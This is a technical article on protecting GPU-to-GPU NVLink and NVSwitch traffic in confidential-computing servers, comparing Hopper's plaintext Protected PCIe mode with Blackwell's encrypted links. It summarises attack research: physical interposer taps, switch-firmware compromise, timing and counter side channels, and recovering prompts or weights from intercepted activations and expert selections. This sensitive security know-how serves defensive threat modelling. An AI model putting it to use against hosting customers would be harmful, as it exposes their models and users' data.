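# Encrypting NVLink and NVSwitch traffic between GPUs in confidential servers

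## GPUs, links and confidential virtual machines

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on a computer without having to trust the people who operate it. A cloud provider's administrators control the host operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones), which normally lets them read whatever a customer's programs hold in memory. Processors with confidential computing block that access in hardware, partly by encrypting the customer's memory. CPU makers introduced the feature first, and NVIDIA then extended it to GPUs, the processors that run AI models, in its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and later in Blackwell (the B200 and B300).

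Large models run on several GPUs, which pass data to each other over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct high-speed link. This traffic bypasses the CPU, and protecting it takes different mechanisms from those that protect the CPU and its connection to each GPU.

### Why a model spans several GPUs

One reason to split a model across GPUs is memory. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) served models of 229 billion and 397 billion parameters on B200s, each with 183 GB of usable memory. At one byte per parameter, the larger model's weights alone take up roughly 397 GB, which requires at least three B200s, or five H100s with 80 GB each. User requests need additional memory because the model keeps a record of every token (word fragment) it has processed so far. The other reason is speed. At four bits per parameter, the smaller model needs roughly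 115 to 130 GB and might just fit on one B200, yet Asad and Grunseid ran it on four and on eight.

What then crosses between the GPUs depends on how the engineers cut the model up. Tensor parallelism splits every layer. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying the activations X, the intermediate numbers that the model computes from the text, by a matrix of weights W. Cut W into eight horizontal strips, one per GPU, and X into eight matching vertical strips, and the product becomes a sum:

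XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X₈W₈

Each of the eight GPUs can compute its own term, but all of them need the total before they can continue. An all-reduce adds the terms and gives every GPU the result. Operations like this, in which GPUs exchange or combine data, are called collectives. A transformer layer usually needs two all-reduces, so a model with 80 layers performs about 160 for each token it generates. If each token has 8,192 activations of two bytes, a single all-reduce covers only 16 KB per conversation. During text generation, the GPUs therefore exchange small amounts of data at a very high rate.

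Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights ("experts") and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The 397-billion-parameter model that Asad and Grunseid tested uses about 17 billion parameters per token. Expert parallelism spreads the experts over the GPUs, so each token's activations travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. Pipeline and data parallelism need less communication between GPUs. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers and passes activations on at the boundaries, while data parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a full copy of the model and its own share of the requests.

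Training adds heavier traffic. After each batch of examples, the GPUs compute gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight, and must combine them into one update. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, note that most of the copying in a training run is between GPUs. Often each GPU also stores only a slice of the weights, and the group reassembles each layer just before using it, with a collective operation called an all-gather. An eavesdropper on the links would get numbers computed from users' prompts during inference, and the weights themselves during this kind of training.

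### Inside an eight-GPU server

HGX is NVIDIA's eight-GPU baseboard. Server makers add CPUs, ordinary memory and networking to build a complete machine. Asad and Grunseid's server, for instance, combines eight B200s with a two-socket Intel Xeon. PCIe connects the CPUs to the GPUs and carries commands, inputs, outputs and, when a model loads, its weights. NVLink connects the GPUs to each other and is much faster. *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host* (2026) gives 128 GB/s for a fifth-generation PCIe connection, counting both directions, and 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth for each H100 or H200. NVIDIA's HGX product page lists NVLink bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s per GPU for the B200 and B300, and 3.6 TB/s for the next generation, Rubin.

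Every link from a GPU ends at an NVSwitch, a chip that passes data between any two GPUs at full speed. If eight GPUs were connected directly, each would have to divide its links among seven neighbours, and any one pair would get a small fraction of the bandwidth. The layout changed between generations, according to NVIDIA's fabric manager guide (NVIDIA, 2019; last revised September 2026). A Hopper board has four NVSwitches, and each GPU has four links to each of two switches and five to each of the other two. A Blackwell board has two NVSwitches, and each GPU has nine links to each. Each GPU has 18 links in both generations, so Blackwell's doubled bandwidth comes from faster links, which carry about 100 GB/s each, compared with 50 on Hopper.

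Hopper's four switches appear to the host as separate devices on the PCIe bus, while Blackwell's two sit behind a ConnectX-7 bridge, a network chip on the GPU board through which the host manages them. In both generations, NVIDIA software called the fabric manager sets up the switches and controls which GPUs can reach each other. A partition is a set of GPUs that the fabric manager connects to each other and separates from the rest. The switches can also copy one GPU's data to many GPUs at once, which is called multicast and speeds up some collectives.

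An NVLink domain is the set of GPUs that can reach one another over NVLink. It contains eight GPUs on an HGX board and 72 in NVIDIA's rack-sized GB200 NVL72.

### One block of weights on its way into a GPU

Suppose a company wants to run its own model on someone else's HGX server, where the weights are stored encrypted on disk. The company's software runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host's operator. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each CVM has its own temporary memory key, which is never exposed to the hypervisor. Devices such as network cards, disks and GPUs also cannot read a CVM's private memory.

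The GPU has to be in confidential computing mode (CC mode), in which it blocks outside access to its memory and exchanges only encrypted data with the CVM. The operator can set this mode, and it takes effect when the GPU next resets. When the CVM starts, its NVIDIA driver and the GPU's firmware run a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens to that secret on an H100. The driver and GPU derive a set of keys from it, including 32 for the copy engines, the GPU units that move blocks of memory. Each of the eight engines has separate keys for each direction and for user and system software.

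The CVM has agreed on keys with a device that behaves like a GPU, and attestation establishes what that device is. The GPU produces a signed report of its identity, firmware and settings, and the signature traces back to a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip at manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, the report holds 64 records, including cryptographic fingerprints of firmware and configuration. A verifier checks the certificates, queries NVIDIA for revocations, and compares the fingerprints with the values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver. The CPU issues a similar report for the CVM. The company should release the key that decrypts its weights only after both reports pass. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives the same order. The GPU accepts no computing work until software in the CVM marks it as ready.

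The CVM can now decrypt the weights, and one block of them is in plaintext in its private memory. The GPU cannot fetch the block from there, so the driver encrypts it with a copy-engine key and places the result in the bounce buffer, a stretch of shared, unprotected memory that both the GPU and the operator can read. A copy engine pulls the encrypted block across PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and writes it into the GPU's protected memory region, which takes up nearly all of the GPU's memory. Results return by the reverse path. The data moves in fairly small pieces. Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls while about 8 GiB returned from a B200, or roughly half a megabyte per call.

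Part of this account relies on NVIDIA's own statements. The CUDA software that handles users' data is closed source, and Gu and colleagues call their description of the data's path a reasoned speculation, based on the keys the software requests and the encryption calls they intercepted. Their description agrees with the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The white paper also describes a faster route for Blackwell, with encryption built into the PCIe link and no bounce buffer, but Gu and colleagues found that both Hopper and Blackwell still used the bounce buffer as of driver version 590.

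The weights are in plaintext once they reach the GPU, because the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on these GPUs is not encrypted. The compute units read it at full speed. Gu and colleagues and Verma and Drean both describe data in GPU memory as plaintext. Asad and Grunseid write that it stays encrypted there, which is wrong for these GPUs. Access control protects the data instead. In CC mode, a firewall on the PCIe side blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers, and a compute unit that has accessed protected memory triggers a fault if it then tries to reach anything outside.

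Gu and colleagues tested the register part of the firewall by reading all of an H100's 16 MB register window, which took about 4.2 million reads. With CC mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what those locations do, so outsiders cannot confirm that they are harmless.

Leaving HBM unencrypted is defensible because the memory chips share a package with the processor, so there are no exposed wires between them to probe. NVIDIA does encrypt memory that sits outside the package. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell server card, for example, encrypts traffic to its external memory chips in confidential mode, according to the release notes for driver 580 (NVIDIA, 2025).

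### What AES-GCM does

The PCIe path and Blackwell's NVLink encryption both use AES-GCM, a cipher that hides the data and lets the receiver detect tampering. The two ends share a 256-bit secret key K. Each message also gets a 96-bit initialization vector (IV), which need not be secret but must never repeat under the same key.

To encrypt, the sender joins the IV to a counter and runs the AES cipher on the pair. The output is 16 bytes that look random to anyone without the key. The sender combines them with the first 16 bytes of data by XOR (adding bit by bit, without carrying), raises the counter by one and repeats. For the i-th piece of plaintext P, the ciphertext C is

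Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(IV, counterᵢ)

The receiver generates the same random-looking bytes and removes them with a second XOR. This encryption alone does not prevent tampering, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. The sender therefore adds a tag. To compute it, the sender treats the pieces of ciphertext as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at a secret point H derived from the key, and masks the result with one more AES output for that IV. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if it does not match the one received.

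Everything depends on never using a key and an IV together twice. If two messages share both, their random-looking bytes are identical and cancel out:

C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

A single repetition is enough for two attacks. An eavesdropper who knows one of the messages, perhaps because it is a block of zeros or part of a published model, can read the other. The masks on the tags also cancel, which leaves a polynomial equation whose only unknown is H. This equation has a limited number of solutions, and an attacker who finds the right one can alter later messages under that key and give them valid tags.

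To avoid repeating an IV, NVIDIA has both ends increment it after every message, and the receiver uses its own count instead of any IV sent with the data. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this also defeats replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later, because the receiver's count has increased and the tag no longer matches. They say each key has 2⁹⁶ − 1 IVs, more than any GPU could use. Yet NVIDIA warns in its release notes that H100 transfers fail once a copy engine's IV space runs out. Presumably part of the 96 bits is a fixed label for the channel and only the rest counts messages. That would also explain how several channels can share a key safely while each keeps its own count, as Gu and colleagues observed. Transfers should fail when the IVs run out, because continuing would repeat them.

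### The links that remain

All of this protects the CVM's memory and the PCIe path into each GPU, but not the links between GPUs. Gu and colleagues list all 44 keys that an H100 and its driver derive from their shared secret, and each one protects traffic between the CPU and that GPU. When a model runs under tensor parallelism, its activations leave one GPU's protected memory at the first all-reduce and pass through an NVSwitch to the others. None of those keys protects the activations in transit, so someone able to tap the links or switches could read or change the data.

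Early releases of CC mode avoided the problem by limiting each CVM to one GPU, which ruled out any model that needs more. Gu and colleagues sketch a software alternative in which each pair of GPUs would share keys, and the sender would encrypt its data into a small unprotected part of GPU memory for the receiver to copy and decrypt. This would add an encryption, an extra copy and a decryption to exchanges that happen more than a hundred times per token. Microsoft had already listed hardware encryption of all NVLink traffic as one requirement for confidential GPU computing when it described an earlier confidential mode on the A100, the GPU generation before Hopper. Hopper lacks this encryption, and its multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, sends NVLink traffic in plaintext and treats the links and switches as trusted. Encryption in the NVLink hardware arrived only with Blackwell.

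## Which attackers the GPU links must withstand

Whether Hopper's plaintext links are secure enough depends on who might attack them. An administrator with passwords poses a different threat from a technician who can take the server apart. Anyone choosing between Protected PCIe mode and encrypted NVLink should decide which of these attackers to defend against before comparing performance.

Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for GPU confidential computing that is broad on the software side. The attacker controls the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices, and can also flash a GPU's firmware, reassign the GPU to another CVM or detach it from the PCIe bus. The model does not guarantee availability, so the operator can always cut a customer off.

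### Four routes to the traffic

A hostile host operating system cannot directly read NVLink traffic, because that traffic bypasses the CPU and its memory. The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard with its own network connection, normally gives technicians access to almost everything in a server. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode block every path from the BMC to customer data and leave it only basic health readings. The GPUs also disable JTAG, a hardware debugging port.

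The host's better route to the GPU traffic is through the switches. In Protected PCIe mode, the customer's CVM controls the four switches. On an eight-GPU Blackwell server, however, the host keeps control of them and runs the fabric manager (Yin and Wang, 2026, *The Serialized Bridge*). Plaintext links would be hard to defend there, because the host, which the threat model treats as an attacker, also configures the switches.

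Attacks from another tenant are a concern only where tenants share switches. Protected PCIe mode avoids this by giving the whole board to one customer. On a Blackwell B300 server, Yin and Wang found 15 possible partitions: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. They ran two confidential tenants at the same time with two GPUs each, and each tenant saw only its own pair, which is good evidence that partitions work when the host sets them up correctly. But a tenant cannot check the routing tables, and with plaintext links a wrong entry could send one customer's data towards another's GPU.

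An attacker who altered the switch firmware would be in the strongest position, because every packet between GPUs passes through a switch. The attacker could copy or change plaintext data. Changing a few numbers in an all-reduce would corrupt a model's answer, and changing gradients could steer a training run. Ordinary link error checks catch only accidental changes, because an attacker who changes a packet can recompute its check value. An AES-GCM tag also catches deliberate changes, provided the switch does not hold the key.

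The last attacker uses a probe and needs physical access to the board or, in a rack-sized system, to the cables between trays. The table compares what each attacker gets, and the right-hand column is for the case where only the GPUs hold the encryption keys.

| Attacker | Plaintext links expose | Encrypted, authenticated links still expose |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile host operating system | Nothing directly; potentially all traffic if the host can reconfigure or subvert the switches | Traffic volume and timing, from any switch counters the host can read; the host can also cut connections |
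| Another tenant on the same switches | Nothing while the partitions hold; data if one fails | Possibly volume and timing, through contention inside the switches |
| Altered switch firmware | Everything passing through that switch, to read, copy or change | Source, destination, size and timing of packets; the switch can also drop or delay them |
| Person with a probe on the board or cables | Whatever crosses the tapped wires; a device that retransmits the signal could also change it | Volume and timing on those wires; the person can also break the link |

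### How much a tap yields

An attacker who steals a language model's activations and can run the model can turn them back into the input text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different inputs to a transformer language model lead to different activations. They also ran billions of collision tests on six models and found no two inputs with matching activations. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact input one token at a time, which is possible because the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. The attacker tries candidates for the first token until the model produces activations that match the stolen ones, then moves on to the second token.

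Recovering a prompt from a small model's hidden states takes little computing power. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran SIPIT on 100 ten-token prompts to GPT-2, and it recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method was slower and recovered 97.5% of prompts at its most thorough setting. Longer prompts and larger models are also at risk. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports reconstructing a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3, with a score of 86.88 out of 100 for matching tokens.

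The exact methods require the model's weights. An operator already has them if the customer runs a public model. For a private model fine-tuned from a public one, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* also describes attacks that use the public model.

All of these experiments started from complete, clean activations. Under tensor parallelism, NVLink carries pieces of each layer's output, spread over 18 links per GPU and mixed with other users' requests. Reassembling them would take substantial work, which none of these studies attempted. But the amount of data is not an obstacle. In the earlier 80-layer example, a 1,000-token prompt produces about 2.6 GB over all 160 all-reduces, and an attacker might need only the 16 MB or so from any one of them.

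Sharded training, in which each GPU stores only a slice of the weights, exposes much more. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, its all-gathers carry the weights twice per training step: once for the forward pass, which runs the model, and once for the backward pass, which computes the gradients. If N GPUs share weights of total size |Θ|, each GPU's share of this traffic per step is, by the formula in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026),

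2 × (N − 1)/N × |Θ|

A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of weights at two bytes each. On eight GPUs, each GPU receives 122.5 GB of weights in the forward pass and the same amount in the backward pass. An attacker who recorded all traffic into and out of one GPU would have the entire model after one forward pass, because that GPU sends the remaining 17.5 GB to the others. At Hopper's full NVLink speed of 450 GB/s in each direction, receiving the 122.5 GB takes about 0.27 seconds. The weights cross the links again at every step, changing only slightly, so the attacker could fill gaps in a recording later.

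Plain data parallelism exposes less because only gradients cross the links, but gradients are still sensitive. Słowikowski and Majewski cite several earlier attacks that reconstruct training examples from them.

Serving software can also send weights over NVLink. *DWDP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA method that spreads a model's experts over several GPUs and lets each GPU fetch the ones it lacks from its neighbours during inference. *FlashBoot* (2026) presents a loader that starts a new instance of a model by copying the weights from a GPU that already holds them. An operator who accepts plaintext links on the assumption that only activations cross them should check that the serving software uses neither method.

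### Physical attacks and NVIDIA's stated scope

NVIDIA's white paper puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, without defining either term. One of its goals is to stop interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code. An interposer is a device inserted between two components to record or alter the signals between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that PCIe analyzers are common in the industry, so using one is presumably a basic attack. At the other extreme, Gu and colleagues give the example of opening a chip package to probe its internal wiring or its HBM, which would probably destroy the chip.

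NVLink falls somewhere between the two. Its wires run outside the chip packages, as PCIe's do, but the white paper does not list it among the buses that must resist interposers. On NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a customer asked about Hopper's plaintext links. NVIDIA confirmed that a physical attack could compromise the data and named three practical obstacles. Analyzers for a proprietary link may be hard to get, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. NVIDIA called Protected PCIe mode an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand.

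Attacks on the memory of confidential CPUs are a useful test of these obstacles. Three attacks using interposers on memory modules became public in 2025. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5 (The Hacker News, 2025). Earlier researchers had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated second-hand logic analyzers not designed for the job.

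So the scarcity of equipment is weak protection over the life of a server. Secrecy about the protocol helps a little more, but outsiders have already worked out part of it. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) used the GPUs' own traffic counters to infer the undocumented packet sizes of second-generation NVLink, which range from 32 to 256 bytes of data. Decoding the electrical signal on a current link would still be much harder.

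Speed is the better argument for NVLink. A DDR5 data line carries roughly 5 billion bits per second. One Hopper link carries 25 GB/s in each direction over two pairs of wires, or about 100 billion bits per second per pair, and Blackwell doubles that. Old logic analyzers cannot record signals that fast. Even for DDR5, the attackers slowed the memory's clock to make recording possible, according to Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs*. Nobody appears to have published a similar way to slow NVLink, or a working NVLink tap of any kind.

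Modifying the board is also harder than it was for memory, where the interposer fits between the module and its slot. NVLink's wires on an HGX board are traces inside the board. But the GPUs are modules that plug into the board through connectors, so an attacker could conceivably place an interposer under a GPU. It would have to pass dozens of very fast signals without degrading them, which requires a well-funded laboratory.

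The third obstacle, disturbed signals, is the least convincing. A customer who rents a server after someone has installed the tap has no undisturbed baseline, and would probably blame faulty hardware for a slow or unreliable link. A device that receives each signal and sends out a clean copy would cause less disturbance. The attacker may also have copied the data by the time a customer notices anything.

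An attacker may not need to tap every wire. Intel's confidential mode requires memory to be spread over at least 16 channels. Chuang and colleagues could watch only one, so they modified the host operating system to put the secret they wanted on that channel. NVLink spreads its traffic over 18 links per GPU, so a tap on one link would catch about an eighteenth of it. That fraction of a model's weights is of limited use, and it is unknown whether that share of the traffic would be enough to recover prompts.

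The cryptographic weakness behind the memory attacks does not carry over to NVLink. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to deterministic encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. Attackers can therefore build a dictionary of ciphertexts and use it to look up secrets. AES-GCM with a fresh IV for every message avoids these repeats. Hopper's links are not encrypted, so an attacker there would need only a clean recording of the traffic.

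For a physical attacker, though, the CPU's memory is an easier target than the GPU links, and an attacker who succeeds there may not need to attack the links. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key that let them sign false attestation reports. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer while running GPU workloads with no protection. A company that releases its weights based on such reports would give them to the attacker, whether or not the real servers encrypt NVLink. NVIDIA promises in its white paper that interposers on DDR memory cannot leak data, but that protection comes from the CPU makers, and Intel (2025) reaffirmed after TEE.fail that it considers such attacks out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

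Encrypting NVLink removes one physical target, but it does not make a server safe from a hostile owner. Customers still need some assurance about where the machine is and who can open it. After TEE.fail, some blockchain projects began to verify that hardware is in a known data centre, or to accept only specific CPUs that they know are in secure places.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides what the GPUs send, but an observer may still see how much they send and when. A model under tensor parallelism produces a burst of all-reduces for every token it generates, so an observer who saw the bursts could count the tokens in an answer.

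The main study of such leaks on NVLink is *NVBleed*. Zhang and colleagues used two machines with eight GPUs each, a DGX-1 with P100s and a Google Cloud server with V100s. These GPUs use the first and second generations of NVLink, with direct connections, no NVSwitch and no encryption. The researchers exploited two signals, contention and performance counters. To detect contention, a spy program repeatedly copied 256 bytes between two GPUs and timed each copy. Copies took over 10% longer when another program used the same link, even for a transfer of four bytes. The performance counters reported the total traffic on a link, including other users' traffic.

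The researchers first showed that two cooperating programs could use contention to pass secret messages at 70.59 kilobits per second, with an error rate of 4.78%. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, had reported 45.5 kilobits per second. A spy program could also tell which of 18 applications a victim was running, ten of them deep learning models. Its accuracy is given as an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one figure with a maximum of 100%.

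| What the spy program identified | Timing only | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|
| Application, victim on two V100s | 96.77% | 97.78% |
| Application, victim on eight V100s | 73.41% | 85.40% |
| Which of 50 3D characters the victim was rendering, two V100s | 86.86% | 91.56% |

The spy and the victim shared a machine and a link in all of these tests. In another test, Zhang and colleagues split a rented four-GPU server into two virtual machines that did not exchange data, and the spy still identified the 3D character with a score of 88.57%. The spy could not create contention from the other virtual machine, so this attack relied on the counters. It worked because an unused NVLink connection linked the GPUs of the two virtual machines, and the counters on the spy's side changed with the victim's traffic.

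A confidential server blocks some of this. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs disable their performance counters in CC mode, though not in the developer variant of that mode, so a customer should check that attestation shows the normal one. But the spy in the split-server test read counters on its own GPU, so a customer sharing a Blackwell board depends on the neighbour's GPU having its counters disabled, which the customer cannot attest. Contention is harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues left NVSwitch for future work. Each GPU on an HGX board has its own links to the switches, so tenants in separate partitions share the switch chips but not the links.

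None of these studies tested encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid did measure the bandwidth and latency of encrypted NVLink on B200s, but did not test what it leaks. Yin and Wang checked which GPUs each tenant could see, but did not look for side channels. Encryption should make little difference to contention, since encrypted packets occupy a link just as plaintext ones do.

Expert parallelism may leak more than activity levels, because the destination of the data depends on the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a model with 24 layers that sends each token to four of 32 experts in every layer. They recorded the selections for 100 million tokens of web text and trained a second model to reconstruct the text from the selections, without using activations. On 32-token pieces of text not used in training, it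 identified 91.2% of the tokens correctly.

Someone watching encrypted links would learn less than this. Suppose eight GPUs hold four experts each, and a GPU sends a token at most once to each of the others. The observer sees which of the other seven GPUs receive the token. At most four do, so there are 99 possibilities per layer, or about 6.6 bits of information, compared with 35,960 possibilities, or 15.1 bits, for the full selection of experts. Over 24 layers the observer could still gather up to 159 bits, while identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. These are upper limits, since the choices in different layers overlap heavily, but the total is so far above 17.6 bits that an attack could still work.

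Batching is the main practical defence, because a busy server handles many users' tokens together and an observer would have to separate them before applying anything like this method. The danger is therefore greatest when a server processes few tokens at a time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*, point out that inference handles relatively few tokens per GPU, and their faster communication method gains most at small batch sizes. Nuriyev and Kulp assumed that the attacker already had clean expert selections from every layer, and they did not test partial ones. When they corrupted some of the selections at random, the attack became less accurate but still worked. They suggest balancing the load between experts or adding dummy work, but did not measure the overhead of either.

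A tenant's information can also leak through parts of the server that NVLink encryption does not cover. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attack in which a spy program and a language model ran on separate GPUs that shared only the host's memory system. By timing its own memory reads, the spy program estimated the length of each answer (with a rank correlation of 0.99) and detected refusals with up to 95.5% accuracy. The attack needs sustained traffic from the GPU to the host, and a production serving system that sent data in bursts leaked too little for the attack to work.

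## Running eight Hopper GPUs in Protected PCIe mode

Hopper's ordinary CC mode treats NVLink and the NVSwitches as untrusted, so the sending GPU has to encrypt data before it leaves, and the receiving GPU has to decrypt it. In its introduction to Protected PCIe, NVIDIA explains that copy engines do this work on Hopper, which adds delay and constrains how data can move. Protected PCIe mode treats the links as trusted, so GPUs can exchange data without this encryption.

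### What copy-engine encryption costs

GPUs on an HGX board normally exchange data without using copy engines. A program running on one GPU's compute units can read or write another GPU's memory directly over NVLink and, in an all-reduce, add incoming numbers to its own as they arrive.

With encryption, a transfer between GPUs happens in separate stages. The compute units first write a complete block of results to memory. A copy engine encrypts the block and computes its authentication tag, and the ciphertext crosses NVLink to a staging area on the second GPU. A copy engine there checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it into protected memory. The second GPU's compute units cannot use the data until this write is complete.

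An all-reduce repeats these stages many times. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collectives, often arranges the GPUs in a ring. Each of the n GPUs cuts its data into n chunks, and in every step it sends one chunk to the next GPU and receives one from the previous GPU. During the first n − 1 steps, each GPU adds its own numbers to the chunk it has just received, which leaves every GPU with the finished sum of one chunk. Another n − 1 steps carry the finished sums around the ring. Each step costs a GPU one encryption and one decryption, so the total for one all-reduce is

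2(n − 1) × 2 = 4(n − 1)

operations per GPU, or 12 with four GPUs and 28 with eight. GPUs cannot simply forward the finished sums in encrypted form, because each pair of neighbours has its own key.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimated the overhead for data-parallel training. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected environment such as a CVM or a GPU in CC mode.) The gradients travelled over NVLink. NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported several GPUs in one CVM, so the researchers emulated NVIDIA's encryption with GPU programs that performed the same AES-GCM work around each transfer.

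The tests covered training for six models, two image classifiers and four language models. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average as without encryption. ResNet-50, an image classifier, slowed the least, by a factor of 3.29, while two versions of GPT-2 slowed by a factor of about 42. The average is presumably a geometric mean, because two values near 42 and four of at least 3.29 have an arithmetic mean above 16. On eight GPUs, the average slowdown rose to a factor of 16, and GPT-2-XL slowed the most, by a factor of 81.8.

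The models differ so much because of how often they communicate. PyTorch, the training software, sends gradients in batches while the GPUs are still computing the remaining gradients. Each training step needs five all-reduces for ResNet-50 and 142 for GPT-2-XL. On four GPUs, these require 60 and 1,704 cryptographic operations, respectively. Without encryption, this communication took up at most 2.6% of GPT-2-XL's training time.

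Most of the added time seems to be a fixed delay per operation. When Lee and colleagues went from two GPUs to four, the encryption overhead tripled, and so did the number of operations. The data each GPU encrypted grew by only half, since the chunks got smaller. An all-reduce ten times as large had only 1.6 times the encryption overhead. By configuring PyTorch to send fewer, larger batches of gradients, the researchers cut GPT-2-XL's slowdown on four GPUs from 41.6 times to 3.03 times, and on two GPUs to 1.62 times.

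These figures depend heavily on the set-up. Memory was short, so the GPT-2 models processed one example at a time on each GPU, which meant little computation relative to the overhead of exchanging gradients. The fixed overhead also comes from the researchers' own programs, and real copy engines may have a different one. Lee and colleagues compared their software with a real H100 in CC mode, and the results were within 16% for the image classifiers and about 1.3% for the language models. But that test used a single GPU, so it covered traffic with the CPU but not the traffic between GPUs, which dominates the results.

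The slowdown also depends on how the training is divided among GPUs. Sharded training of GPT-2-XL on two GPUs, which makes only five exchanges per step, took 21% longer with encryption. The study is therefore good evidence that encrypting many separate messages is very slow, but weak evidence of how much encryption would slow training on Hopper's own hardware.

Such a scheme would handle inference even less well, because inference sends smaller and more frequent messages. The 80-layer model from the earlier example performs about 160 all-reduces per token. In a ring of eight, each GPU would perform 160 × 28 = 4,480 cryptographic operations per token. If each operation took two microseconds and they ran one after another, they would add about 9 milliseconds per token. Serving software could reduce this delay with all-reduce methods that need fewer steps, but every layer would still have some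 delay.

### What the mode changes

In Protected PCIe mode, the host assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches to one CVM. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs works as in ordinary CC mode, but traffic between GPUs crosses NVLink in plaintext. Programs can again access another GPU's memory directly.

| | Ordinary CC mode on Hopper | Protected PCIe mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per CVM | One | Eight |
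| CVMs with GPUs per server | Up to eight | One |
| CPU–GPU traffic | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU–GPU traffic | Not available | Plaintext over NVLink |
| New PCIe keys while the CVM runs | Yes | No |
| Devices to attest | One GPU | Eight GPUs and four switches |

The two modes cannot share a server. NVIDIA supports either eight GPUs in CC mode, each available to its own CVM, or eight in Protected PCIe mode, all in the same CVM. A customer who needs two connected Hopper GPUs therefore has to take all eight. Lee and colleagues criticise this restriction because many research clusters and cloud customers use fewer than eight.

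Protected PCIe mode also adds the switches, their firmware and the wiring between the chips to the trusted computing base. Attestation lets the customer check which firmware the switches run.

### Setting up the server

NVIDIA supports Protected PCIe mode only on air-cooled HGX boards with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches, so liquid-cooled servers do not qualify. The CPU must support SEV-SNP or TDX. When NVIDIA announced general availability, it listed AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) lists only Emerald Rapids among the Intel processors for Hopper, so anyone planning to use Granite Rapids should check with NVIDIA first.

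For Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA first required HGX firmware 1.7.0 and driver 570, which came with CUDA 12.8 (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs). Its August 2025 release notes for driver 580 raised the minimum firmware to 1.8.0. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, the company does not support downgrading a Secure AI server from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

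Server makers publish their own tested combinations of firmware and drivers. *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* (Hailu, Lenovo Press, 2026) lists two Hopper machines, an AMD model with firmware 1.8.1 and driver 580, and an Intel model with firmware 1.7.0 and driver 570. The Intel model's combination is below NVIDIA's newer minimum.

In Nertney's procedure, the administrator first turns on the CPU's confidential computing features in the host's BIOS and prevents the host from loading NVIDIA's GPU driver. If that driver claimed a GPU, the host could not pass the GPU to the CVM.

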